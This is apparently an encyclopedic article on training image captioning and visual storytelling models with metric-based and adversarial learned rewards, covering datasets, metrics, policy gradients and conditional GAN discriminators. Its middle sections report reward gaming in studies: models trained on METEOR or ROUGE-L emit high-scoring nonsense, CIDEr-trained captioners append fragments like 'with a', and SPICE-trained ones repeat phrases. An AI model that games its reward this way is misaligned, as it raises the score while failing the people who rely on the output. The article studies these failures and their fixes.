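# Adversarial Reward Learning for Image Captioning and Visual Storytelling

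## Image captioning, visual storytelling and how such systems are trained

Adversarial reward learning is a way to train a text-writing program when nobody has a good formula for judging its text. It uses two neural networks. The policy, or generator, writes a text one word at a time. The discriminator learns to tell human text from machine text, and its output serves as the reward, the number the policy is trained to maximize. From 2017 on, several research groups tried the method on programs that describe photographs or tell stories about them. They wanted an alternative to the older training signals, which were the likelihood of human reference texts and automatic scores that count the words a machine text shares with those references.

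An image captioning system takes one photograph and returns a sentence describing it. A visual storytelling system takes several photographs in order, normally five, and returns a short story with about one sentence for each. *No Metrics Are Perfect* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows captions and stories written for the same pictures of two children. One caption, "Two kids sitting on a porch with their backpacks on," can be checked against the photograph. One person wrote a story about a brother and sister who are excited about the first day of school, tell their mother how happy they are and get ready to get in the car. Another wrote about siblings who make up after the brother refuses to talk to his sister. Neither story is wrong, although the school, the car and the parents do not appear in the pictures. Stories are harder to score than captions because two good stories about the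 same photographs may have almost nothing in common.

### The datasets

Most captioning research uses MSCOCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday scenes from the photo site Flickr. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, paid online workers to describe each image in at least eight words. The instructions told workers to cover the important parts of the scene and leave out proper names, anything a person might be saying, and anything that might have happened before or after, which excluded most of what goes into a story. The dataset has 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images, with five captions per image and 40 for 5,000 of the test images.

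The organisers keep the official test captions private, so most papers use Andrej Karpathy's split of the public images, as the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021) notes. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) uses this split, with 113,287 images for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. Flickr30k is smaller, with 31,783 images. Young, Lai and colleagues collected 158,915 captions for them, again five per image, in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*.

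The standard story dataset is VIST. To build it, Huang, Ferraro and colleagues (*Visual Storytelling*, 2016) gathered 10,117 Flickr albums with 210,819 photographs. Each album had 10 to 50 pictures taken within 48 hours. Two workers each picked at least five photographs from an album and wrote a story about them. Three more workers then each chose one of those two selections and wrote a new story for it. Each album therefore has five human stories, but when researchers use all five as references for one machine story, some may be about a different selection of photographs.

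*The Steep Road to Happily Ever After* (2019) counts 50,200 stories in the VIST dataset, with 40,155 for training, 4,990 for validation and 5,055 for testing. Most groups drop a few stories with broken images. The dataset also has plain captions for the same photographs. "Man", "woman", "standing" and "sitting" are typical of the captions, while "went", "today" and "decided" are typical of the stories. *VIST-GPT* (2025), which applies large language models to visual storytelling, still uses VIST.

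### The encoder-decoder model and cross-entropy training

Most captioning systems of this period follow a design that Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) borrowed from machine translation in *Show and Tell*. An encoder, a convolutional network already trained to classify images, turns the photograph into a list of numbers. A decoder, a recurrent network, starts from those numbers and produces the sentence. At each step it scores every word in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The system picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder, and repeats until it picks an end marker. For stories, Huang and colleagues ran a second recurrent network over the whole series of images before decoding.

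Cross-entropy training, also known as maximum likelihood training, adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the human caption becomes more probable. For an image $I$ with the human caption $w_1^*, \dots, w_T^*$, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t^* \mid I, w_1^*, \dots, w_{t-1}^*).$$

If the network gives the human's next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.61. The loss depends only on the probability of the human's word, so if the human wrote "dog", the loss is the same whether the network gives the remaining probability to "puppy" or to "toaster".

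Rennie and colleagues name two further problems. The first, called exposure bias, is that the network learns to continue the beginning of a human-written text but in use must continue its own words, so an early mistake can lead to more. The second is that the training loss differs from the scores later used to judge the captions.

A third complaint is about style. Dai, Fidler and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Diverse and Natural Image Descriptions via a Conditional GAN* that likelihood training favours frequent phrases from the training set and so produces correct but stiff sentences. The problem is worse in stories. Huang and colleagues first generated theirs with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial sentences at every step, and got lines such as "This is a picture of a dog." Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word each time, gave livelier stories and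 raised their score on METEOR, an automatic metric, from 23.1 to 27.8. The same change lowered the score for captions.

### How researchers score a caption

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers usually use a formula to compare a machine caption with human-written references. The five common scores compare the captions without using the photograph. Several use n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words.

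BLEU comes from machine translation and measures precision: the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It clips the counts, so a candidate that repeats "the" three times gets credit for one "the" if no reference has more than one. With $P_n$ for the clipped precision at length *n*,

$$\text{BLEU}_N = b \cdot \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_n\Big).$$

The factor $b$ penalises short captions. It equals 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the closest reference, and otherwise $e^{1-r/c}$, where $r$ is the reference length and $c$ the candidate length. BLEU-4, the usual version, uses *n* from 1 to 4. Because the formula takes a geometric mean of the precisions, a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero.

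ROUGE-L comes from text summarisation. It finds the longest series of words that the candidate and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this series by the candidate's length gives a precision $P$, and dividing it by the reference's length gives a recall $R$. The score combines the two as $(1+\beta^2)RP/(R+\beta^2P)$. Setting $\beta = 1.2$ gives recall more weight than precision.

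METEOR, another translation metric, pairs the words of the two sentences one to one. Matches can be exact words, shared stems, paraphrases, or synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. The score is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, reduced by a penalty when the matched words are split into many separate pieces.

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed their metric for captions from the start. CIDEr weights each n-gram by how often it occurs in the sentence, times the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number of images whose references contain it. "A" occurs with nearly every image and so weighs almost nothing; "giraffe" weighs a lot. The weights for one sentence form a vector $g^n$, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the candidate $c$ and the $m$ references $s_j$:

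$$\text{CIDEr} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}.$$

The MSCOCO server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which adds clipping and a length penalty so that repeating a word likely to be correct does not inflate the score. CIDEr-D also multiplies the result by 10, and papers usually report it times 100, so values above 100 are common. The metric is still in use. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to descriptions of traffic scenes.

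SPICE (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares captions by their claims about objects, attributes and relations instead of by n-grams. A parser breaks each caption into these small claims. For example, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields the claims that there is a girl, that she is young, that she is standing and that there is a court, among others. The SPICE score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over these claims, with WordNet synonyms counting as matches, and it does not measure grammar.

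### One caption scored by hand

Anderson and colleagues quote two MSCOCO captions that different people wrote for the same image: "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". The captions mean nearly the same thing but share no words.

In this example, the candidate is the "shiny metal pot" caption, and the references are the "pan on the stove" caption and an invented one, "Chopped vegetables are cooking in a saucepan on the stove". Only one of the candidate's nine words, "a", occurs in a reference, so the single-word precision is 1/9. The references have ten words each, so the length penalty is $e^{1-10/9} = 0.89$ and BLEU-1 is 0.10. BLEU-4 is zero because no pair of neighbouring words matches. CIDEr is close to zero because "a" carries almost no weight. METEOR and SPICE are slightly higher because they use WordNet, which lists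 "veggie" as a synonym of "vegetable".

Now score a false caption, "The pan on the stove has a cat in it", against the same references.

| | True caption ("shiny metal pot") | False caption ("has a cat in it") |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 1 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Two-word runs matched | 0 of 8 | 6 of 9 |
| Three-word runs matched | 0 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| Four-word runs matched | 0 of 6 | 3 of 7 |
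| BLEU-1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.80 |

BLEU was designed for whole collections of sentences, where chance mismatches average out, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Still, the effect shows up in real data. Dai and colleagues scored pairs of human captions for the same image. For a baseball photograph, "a baseball player swinging a bat at a ball" got a BLEU-4 of 0.65, while "the umpire stands over a catcher as the batter swings" got 0.01.

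Averaging does not remove the problem either. Chen and colleagues scored one human caption per test image against five others and got a BLEU-4 of only 0.217. Vinyals and colleagues had already reported 0.277 for their 2014 captioner, on different MSCOCO images. The captioner was better than people at using the most common wording, but it would be odd to conclude that it described pictures better.

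How well the scores agree with human opinion depends on what people are asked. Vedantam and colleagues asked people which of two captions was closer in meaning to a human reference, and CIDEr agreed with the majority 84% of the time when it had 48 references per image. Anderson and colleagues instead measured how often people rated a system's captions as good as or better than a human's. Across 15 competition systems plus human captions, the correlation with that figure was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.53 for METEOR, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4. The gap is large, although there were only 16 data points and the researchers were presenting SPICE as their own metric. For stories, all three metrics that Huang and colleagues tested agreed poorly with human ratings. On 3,000 VIST stories, the correlation was 0.22 for METEOR, the highest of the three, and 0.08 for BLEU.

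### Training on a reward

A metric such as CIDEr cannot simply replace the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary training relies on measuring how the loss changes when a weight changes slightly, but CIDEr is computed from a finished list of words, and a slight change in a weight either leaves those words the same or replaces some of them outright. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by treating each word as an action and the network that chooses the words as the policy, which receives a reward $r$ once the caption is complete.

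The simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, draws a caption $w^s$ at random from the policy's own probabilities, computes its reward, and changes the weights in the direction

$$(r(w^s) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s).$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the sampled caption more probable. The number in front of it sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Without the baseline $b$, which serves as a reference level, training would try to make every caption with a positive reward more probable, even a bad one, and the training signal would be very noisy. Subtracting $b$ leaves the average direction unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled caption, because the probabilities of all possible captions sum to one and the baseline's contribution therefore averages to zero.

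Rennie and colleagues proposed a convenient baseline in a method they called self-critical sequence training (SCST). The current model writes a second caption greedily, as it would in normal use, and that caption's reward serves as $b$. Training makes a sampled caption more probable if its reward is higher than $b$ and less probable if it is lower.

Suppose the greedy caption for a photograph is "a dog chasing a ball", with a reward of 0.7, and the sampled caption is "a puppy chasing a ball", with a reward of 0.9, so the difference is +0.2. Suppose the policy had only three options for the second word: "dog" with probability 0.5, "puppy" with 0.3 and "cat" with 0.2. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than in practice, the score of "puppy" rises by $0.2 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.14$. The scores of "dog" and "cat" fall by 0.2 times their probabilities, or 0.10 and 0.04. After softmax, the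 probability of "puppy" rises from 0.30 to 0.35, while "dog" falls from 0.50 to 0.46 and "cat" from 0.20 to 0.19. If the sampled caption's reward had been 0.5, the difference would have been −0.2 and the probability of "puppy" would have fallen to about 0.26. The same factor of +0.2 multiplies the updates for "chasing" and "ball", although those words are in both captions and did not cause the difference in reward.

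In practice, SCST starts from a model already trained with cross-entropy. With CIDEr as the reward, it raised the CIDEr score of Rennie and colleagues' simplest model from 90.9 to 106.3. Their best system scored 114.7 on the official MSCOCO server, where the previous record was 104.9. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) got better results without extra computation by changing only the baseline. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still trains first with cross-entropy and then on CIDEr, with the average reward of several captions as the baseline.

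The update works with any reward that assigns a number to a finished text, even if that number is a poor measure of quality. A policy can therefore learn to raise a metric while its text gets worse. The reward can also come from another neural network instead of a word-overlap metric.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, supplied such a network. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an artificial example, originally an image. A discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an example $x$ is real. The two train in turns on a single objective, which $D$ tries to raise and $G$ tries to lower:

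$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving because the other does. They prove that in the ideal case the game ends when the generator's output has the same distribution as the real data. The discriminator can then do no better than assign every sample a probability of 1/2 of being real.

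The generator learns through backpropagation, which traces an error back through each step of a network to find how every weight should change. This requires each step to be differentiable, a condition that *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states for both the generator and the discriminator. Image generation meets this condition because the generator can adjust a pixel slightly, for example by making it darker, in response to the discriminator's gradient. Text generation does not, because, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *SeqGAN*, a "slight change" to a word usually does not correspond to anything in the dictionary. If a small adjustment of the weights moves the probability of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.51, the sampled word will most likely still be "dog", and the discriminator's output will not change. If the word does change to "cat", the output jumps, so neither case gives a usable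 gradient.

Yu and colleagues solved this by treating the generator as a policy and using the discriminator's probability that a text is real as the reward. Computing the policy gradient requires only the reward's value and the policy's word probabilities, so no gradient has to pass through the sampled words. Dai and colleagues then applied the approach to captioning with a conditional GAN. Both networks receive the photograph, because a sentence can sound human and still describe a different picture.

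## Experiments that used automatic metrics as the reward

A metric such as CIDEr or METEOR can supply a reward without the extra work of training a discriminator. Researchers can test whether these metrics make good rewards by training the same model separately on each one, then checking its scores on the others and reading its output. Wang and colleagues did this for stories in 2018, in the paper that introduced their own learned reward, Adversarial REward Learning (AREL). Rennie and colleagues had already done it for captions, with quite different results.

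### One story model, four rewards

Wang and colleagues took a VIST story model already trained with cross-entropy and trained it further by policy gradient, with BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L or CIDEr as the reward. The table gives the scores on the test stories, multiplied by 100.

| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 62.3 | 22.5 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
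| METEOR | 68.1 | 15.4 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 22.6 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 22.5 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

Training with METEOR as the reward raised the METEOR score by 5.4 points but reduced CIDEr to nearly zero. Training with ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-L by 4.1 points, while BLEU-4 and CIDEr fell to zero. Both models produced nonsense. The METEOR-trained model's output included "They were to be a of the. They were to be in the." The ROUGE-L-trained model repeated "we the was a . and to the ." This is reward gaming, in which the policy raises its reward while the quality the reward is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

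When METEOR was the reward, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L rose along with it, so a researcher who checked only those three scores would have wrongly concluded that the stories had improved. Of the metrics Huang and colleagues tested, METEOR had matched human ratings of VIST stories best, though still poorly.

### Why the nonsense scores well

ROUGE-L allows gaps of any length between matching words, and it gives "the", "was" and "to", which occur in almost every story, the same credit as "beach" or "wedding".

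Suppose the human story is the 18-word "We took the kids to the beach. It was a sunny day and we went to the pier." The ROUGE-trained model's phrase, repeated twice, has 14 words without the punctuation, and nine of them match the human story in order: "we the to the was a and to the". Precision is 9/14 and recall is 9/18, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.55. A sensible story that also has 14 words, "The family drove down to the coast for the afternoon. Everyone enjoyed the sunshine.", matches only "the to the the" and scores 0.24.

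The other metrics detect this trick. The nonsense shares no three-word sequence with the human story, so its BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are zero, and CIDEr gives almost no weight to very common words. These results are consistent with the ROUGE-trained model's row in the table, where BLEU-1 is still 58.1 but the scores for longer phrases are almost zero.

METEOR is a little harder to fool because it penalises scattered matches. If $m$ words match and they fall into $ch$ unbroken pieces, the penalty is

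$$\text{Pen} = \gamma\left(\frac{ch}{m}\right)^{\theta},$$

and METEOR multiplies the word-matching score by $1 - \text{Pen}$. The constant $\gamma$ is below 1. Even if every matched word stands alone, $ch/m$ is only 1, so the penalty never exceeds $\gamma$ and part of the score always survives.

The METEOR-trained model also kept some short phrases intact. In its sentence "They were to be in the", at least five of the six words match the human story about the first day of school, in three pieces: "they were", "to" and "in the". METEOR does not require a sentence to contain a noun or describe an event, and this one does neither.

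### BLEU and CIDEr gave too weak a signal

Training with BLEU or CIDEr as the reward did not produce nonsense, but it barely changed the score it was meant to raise. BLEU training moved BLEU-4 from 13.7 to 13.9, and CIDEr training lowered CIDEr from 8.7 to 8.1. Wang and colleagues report one score per reward and no spread over repeated runs, so changes this small may be due to chance. However, human judges found the CIDEr-trained stories easier to tell from human ones.

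The likely cause is that most stories, including sensible ones, score close to zero on both metrics. One machine story begins "I had a great time at the restaurant today. The food was delicious." The human reference praises nutritious food, tasty chicken and a colourful display of fruit. The two texts share "of food" and "food was" but no run of three words, so the machine story's BLEU-3 score is zero. The story is dull and repetitive, but it is coherent and on topic, and it should score higher than a string of random words.

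Such scores give a policy gradient little signal. If the sampled story and the baseline both score near zero, their difference is near zero too, so the weights hardly change, whether the story is good or bad. BLEU is especially prone to this because a reward has to score texts one at a time and, as Chen and colleagues point out, matches of three or four words are rare in a single sentence.

CIDEr has a related problem because it measures how close a text is to the consensus of the references, and five people who write about the same album may have no consensus. *BERT-hLSTMs* (2020), a paper on story generation, likewise says that a good reward is harder to find for stories than for captions because many quite different stories are all good.

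METEOR and ROUGE-L gave the policy a clear direction, but the policy gamed them and produced bad text. BLEU and CIDEr did not reward nonsense in this experiment, but they were weak rewards because their scores did not separate most sensible stories from worthless ones. These two problems need different fixes, and a learned reward for stories has to avoid both.

### Why CIDEr works better for captions

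Five captions of one photograph usually name the same objects and often use the same phrases. Rennie and colleagues started from a cross-entropy captioner with a CIDEr score of 90.9, about ten times the story model's 8.7. A sampled caption is therefore much more likely to get a reward that reflects its quality. They trained this captioner on each of the four metrics.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
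|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 28.6 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 90.9 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 97.7 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 94.4 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 106.3 |

Each reward gave the best result on its own metric. CIDEr became the usual reward for captions because training on it also raised the other three scores, and mixing several metrics into one reward did no better overall. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered all the other scores, with CIDEr falling by ten points. The story experiment showed the same pattern more strongly, so METEOR is a problematic reward for both captions and stories.

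Higher scores on four metrics still don't prove that captions are better, because all four metrics count shared words. Training on CIDEr also caused problems that the scores did not show. *Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions* (Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues, 2018) measured a smaller vocabulary after CIDEr training. CIDEr-trained models also tended to end captions in the middle of a phrase.

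### Captions that end in "with a"

Vedantam and colleagues expected people to game CIDEr, so their CIDEr-D variant adds clipping and a length penalty. The penalty multiplies the score by $e^{-(l_c - l_s)^2/72}$, where $l_c$ and $l_s$ are the candidate and reference lengths. An eight-word caption therefore loses about 5% against a ten-word reference.

Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr-D and found that, despite these defences, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains. Two extra words bring a short caption closer to the length of the references. Many references contain "with a", so the fragment may also match. If it doesn't, it lowers the score very little because the words are so common.

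To stop captions from ending in words like "a", Rennie and colleagues counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word when computing the reward. Human captions almost never end in "a", so the pair formed by "a" and the end marker is rare. CIDEr gives rare pairs a large weight, and the score drops when such a pair has no match in the human captions. Rennie and colleagues report that the change removed the problem completely. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) describes the same fault in video captions, such as "a woman is talking to a", and found that the same change prevented most of it.

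Training a captioner on CIDEr can produce many captions that break off mid-phrase. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a captioner this way with publicly available code and found that 46.4% of its captions were cut off. For a second model, which could focus on different parts of the image, the share was 72.7% on the official MSCOCO test. One incomplete caption, "A man doing a trick on a skateboard on a", had a CIDEr score of 146.5, far above the average for a complete caption.

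Guo and colleagues then cut off the bad endings and scored the captions again, which shows how much of the improvement came from the fragments. CIDEr training had raised the simpler model's CIDEr score from 89.8 to 101.8. Without the fragments, the score was 96.1, so the fragments accounted for nearly half of the gain. METEOR fell to 23.9, slightly below its value of 24.2 before CIDEr training, but BLEU-4 stayed above its starting value.

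Their solution was to restrict the policy's choice of words. At each step, the model could sample only words that continued a three- or four-word sequence found at least five times in the training captions. This cut the average number of choices from more than 9,000 to 56 and eliminated the bad endings. Ten volunteers compared the four-word version with the ordinary CIDEr-trained model on 200 images. They preferred the restricted model 400 times and the ordinary one 251 times, with 349 ties, even though the ordinary model had the higher CIDEr score, 105.7 against 102.0. A later version used a small language model to choose the permitted words and scored 105.9 with no bad endings, so the bad endings were not necessary for a high score.

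*CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) found that on datasets with longer sentences than MSCOCO's, models trained on CIDEr-D repeated the same word several times to reach the length of the references. Training on the paper's revised metric, also called CIDEr-R, produced more descriptive captions.

### SPICE as a reward

SPICE seemed a promising alternative because its scores had agreed well with human ratings in Anderson and colleagues' tests. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, used it as the only reward and got long, repetitive captions. For a photograph of a fire truck, the model wrote about a double-decker bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" and continued to the 30-word limit.

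SPICE does not measure grammar, and it compares sets of claims, so it does not penalize a caption for repeating a claim. Its high correlation with human ratings was measured on captions from systems that had not been trained on SPICE. Those systems produced more or less normal sentences, so a metric that ignored grammar could still rank them well. A policy trained with SPICE as the reward could stop producing normal sentences without lowering its reward.

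Liu and colleagues argue that a good metric should give high scores to captions that people like, and that people should like the captions that get high scores. In their view, SPICE meets the first condition but not the second. The first can be enough for a metric that only ranks existing systems, but a reward must also meet the second because training pushes the model toward whatever scores highest.

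The SPIDEr reward adds SPICE and CIDEr with equal weight, so that CIDEr discourages ungrammatical text. On the MSCOCO server, a model trained on a weighted mix of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr beat the one trained on SPIDEr on every metric reported, with a CIDEr score of 101.3 against 100.0. The model trained with likelihood alone scored 94.7.

Human ratings put the two rewards in the opposite order. Three raters judged each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority rating was used. With likelihood training alone, 38% of the captions were at least okay. Both rewards raised that share, and it was four percentage points higher with SPIDEr than with the mix. A sign test gave p = 0.014 for the difference between the two rewards and p = 0.003 for the mix against likelihood training. Raters also judged 505 human captions for other images, and 87% were at least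 okay, a far higher share than for any of the systems.

This is good evidence that the reward with the higher automatic scores can produce worse captions, but weaker evidence that SPICE itself improves them, because SPIDEr both adds SPICE to the mix and drops BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. A model trained on CIDEr alone would have separated the two effects, but the significance tests did not include one. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) found that CIDEr and SPIDEr were the best rewards overall, but that SPIDEr took longer because SPICE is very slow to compute. This matters because training needs a reward for every sampled caption.

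### Why researchers turned to learned rewards

Dai and colleagues, who built some of the first adversarial captioners, mainly objected to likelihood training, which they blamed for rigid sentences with little variety. They also criticised BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr for favouring the same safe wording. They mentioned earlier work that used BLEU and CIDEr as rewards only to explain how their own method differed technically, and did not accuse those systems of gaming the metrics.

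Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017) similarly complained in *Speaking the Same Language* that captioners used too few different words and overused the most frequent captions, which made their output easy to recognise as machine-written. Their ordinary captioner described four different skiing photographs as "a man riding skis down a snow covered slope". They briefly discussed metric rewards and objected that these do not directly encourage diversity, since a caption made of frequent phrases is more likely to match a reference than one with rarer wording.

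Researchers debated metric rewards more in 2018. In *Improving Image Captioning with Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2018) objected that training on one metric does not reliably improve the others. They also thought the 2017 systems had sacrificed too much accuracy for natural and varied language, so they combined a discriminator with a metric instead of replacing the metric. Dognin and colleagues argued that the metrics miss much of the connection between a caption's meaning and the image, and do not encourage natural language.

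Wang and colleagues shared the older complaint that likelihood training leads to plain, limited stories. In the introduction to the AREL paper, they added that using METEOR as the reward can produce nonsense that scores well, and they used this to argue for learning the reward from human stories.

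## How conditional GAN captioners turn a discriminator into a reward

Researchers used learned rewards for image captioning a year before Wang and colleagues built one for visual storytelling. Two concurrent projects in 2017, one by Dai and colleagues and the other by Shetty and colleagues, each paired a caption generator with a discriminator that receives both the photograph and the text. In 2018, Dognin and colleagues introduced a way to train such a pair with less computation.

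In all three systems, the policy learns to raise the discriminator's estimated probability that its captions are human-written, while the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest captions. A reward updated in this way is called a co-trained reward. CIDEr, by contrast, is a fixed formula, so a policy that scores higher by ending its captions in "with a" can keep doing so indefinitely. A co-trained discriminator soon trains on those captions as examples of machine-written text and can learn to score them lower.

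The systems differ in what the discriminator compares and in how its score reaches the policy's weights.

### Scoring one sentence against one photograph

Dai and colleagues call their discriminator an evaluator. A convolutional network turns the photograph $I$ into a vector $f(I)$. An LSTM, a recurrent network that can carry information across many words, turns the sentence $S$ into a vector $h(S)$ of the same length. The score is

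$$r(I,S) = \sigma\big(f(I)\cdot h(S)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The dot product is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts it to a probability, so a dot product of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. The policy has networks of the same kind with separate weights. It also takes a random vector of 1,024 numbers as input, so it can generate different captions for one photograph.

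The formula contains no rule about grammar or about objects, so what the score measures depends entirely on the training examples. Dai and colleagues used three kinds for each photograph: captions people wrote for it, captions the policy wrote for it, and captions people wrote for other photographs. The evaluator's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\log r] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1-r)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[\log(1-r)].$$

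The first term rewards high scores for the correct human captions, and the other two reward low scores for all other captions. Dai and colleagues chose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by testing values on validation images. Shetty and colleagues use the same three terms with equal weights. Dognin and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to ½, so the two negative terms together count as much as the correct human captions.

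It is possible to work out the best score for any sentence under this objective. For a given photograph, let $p_h$ be the probability that a person writes the sentence, $p_g$ the probability that the policy writes it, and $p_m$ the probability that it turns up as a caption borrowed from another photograph. The objective is then highest at

$$r^* = \frac{p_h}{p_h + \alpha p_g + \beta p_m}.$$

If the policy wrote exactly as people do and a sentence never appeared as a mismatch, that sentence's ideal score would be 2/3 when $\alpha$ is 1/2, compared with 1/2 in an ordinary GAN. The formula also mildly penalizes stock phrases. "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" appears as a mismatch more often than a sentence about one particular surfer, so its $p_m$ is higher and its score lower.

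### Why the discriminator needs mismatched captions

In theory, the discriminator doesn't need the third kind of example. People almost never write a kitchen caption for a photograph of a beach, so $p_h$ is close to zero there, and an ideal discriminator would score the caption near zero whenever the policy wrote it. But a real network learns whatever most easily separates its examples. If every human caption comes with its own photograph, the wording alone may be enough to tell human from machine. Chen and colleagues, who combined a discriminator with a metric in 2018, call this kind of training naive because it never tests whether a human sentence matches the picture.

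If a discriminator only has to separate human captions from generated ones, it can reach the maximum of its objective, zero, without using the image. It would need to recognise machine wording perfectly, giving every human caption a score of 1 and every generated caption a score of 0. The policy would then get the highest reward for any fluent, human-sounding sentence, whether or not it described the image.

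We can now add mismatched captions with a weight of ½. Each human sentence is then a positive example with its own photograph and a negative example with a different one. A discriminator that ignores pictures must give the sentence the same score both times. The best single score is $1/(1+\tfrac12) = 0.67$, which gives an objective of $\ln 0.67 + \tfrac12 \ln 0.33 = -0.95$. A discriminator that compares the sentence with the picture can get much closer to zero, so training now pushes it to use the picture.

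Shetty and colleagues, whose discriminator judges several captions together, report that mismatched examples were important too. Without them, the discriminator could have relied on how varied the captions were and ignored whether they fit the image.

In the one direct test, the effect was smaller than this argument might suggest. Li, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Diverse and Accurate Visual Captions by Comparative Adversarial Learning*, rebuilt Dai and colleagues' captioner with and without the third term. They then used each generated caption to search for its photograph, with each system's own discriminator ranking the images. The right photograph came first 16.1% of the time with the term and 14.2% without it. Both policies had already learned from matched pairs during likelihood training, which probably helped keep the captions on topic.

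### Rewards for unfinished sentences

Dai and colleagues' evaluator can only score a complete sentence, so a caption of up to 16 words earns a single number at the end. They found that this made training very slow and that the signal faded along the chain of words. Their remedy, which they took from SeqGAN, estimates a reward after every word. The policy finishes the partial sentence $S_{1:t}$ sixteen times by sampling, the evaluator scores all sixteen results, and the average serves as the value of the words so far:

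$$V(I, S_{1:t}) \approx \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} r\big(I,\, S_{1:t} \oplus c_k\big).$$

Here $c_k$ is the $k$-th sampled completion and $\oplus$ joins it to the partial sentence. Researchers call these completions Monte Carlo rollouts.

For example, a captioner describing a photograph of a surfer may have generated "a man riding a" so far. If the discriminator gives completions that continue with "wave" an average score of 0.6 and those that continue with "horse" an average of 0.1, the low reward applies specifically to the choice of "horse". If the whole caption received one reward, the four words before "horse" would get the same low reward.

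The policy's weights move in the direction

$$\sum_t \sum_w \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(w \mid I, S_{1:t-1})\; V(I, S_{1:t-1} \oplus w),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's probability for the word $w$ and the inner sum runs over the vocabulary. Unlike REINFORCE and SCST, this formula needs no baseline. Because it covers every possible next word, adding the same constant to every word's value makes no difference, and only the differences between words matter.

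The method requires a lot of computation. A 16-word caption needs sixteen completions after each of its first fifteen words, so the policy must generate 240 extra sentences and the evaluator must score them. When Dai and colleagues extended the system to whole paragraphs, they froze the part of the network that plans the sentences after its initial training and updated only the part that chooses words, partly to reduce the number of completions.

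Dai and colleagues also used the evaluator after training. During beam search, they kept the partial sentences with the highest expected reward from the evaluator instead of the most probable ones, because this gave better results. Li and colleagues sample several captions and keep the one their discriminator scores highest. Both systems therefore use the discriminator as a training reward and as a filter, and comparing their final captions with those of an ordinary captioner does not show how much each use contributes.

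### Judging five captions together

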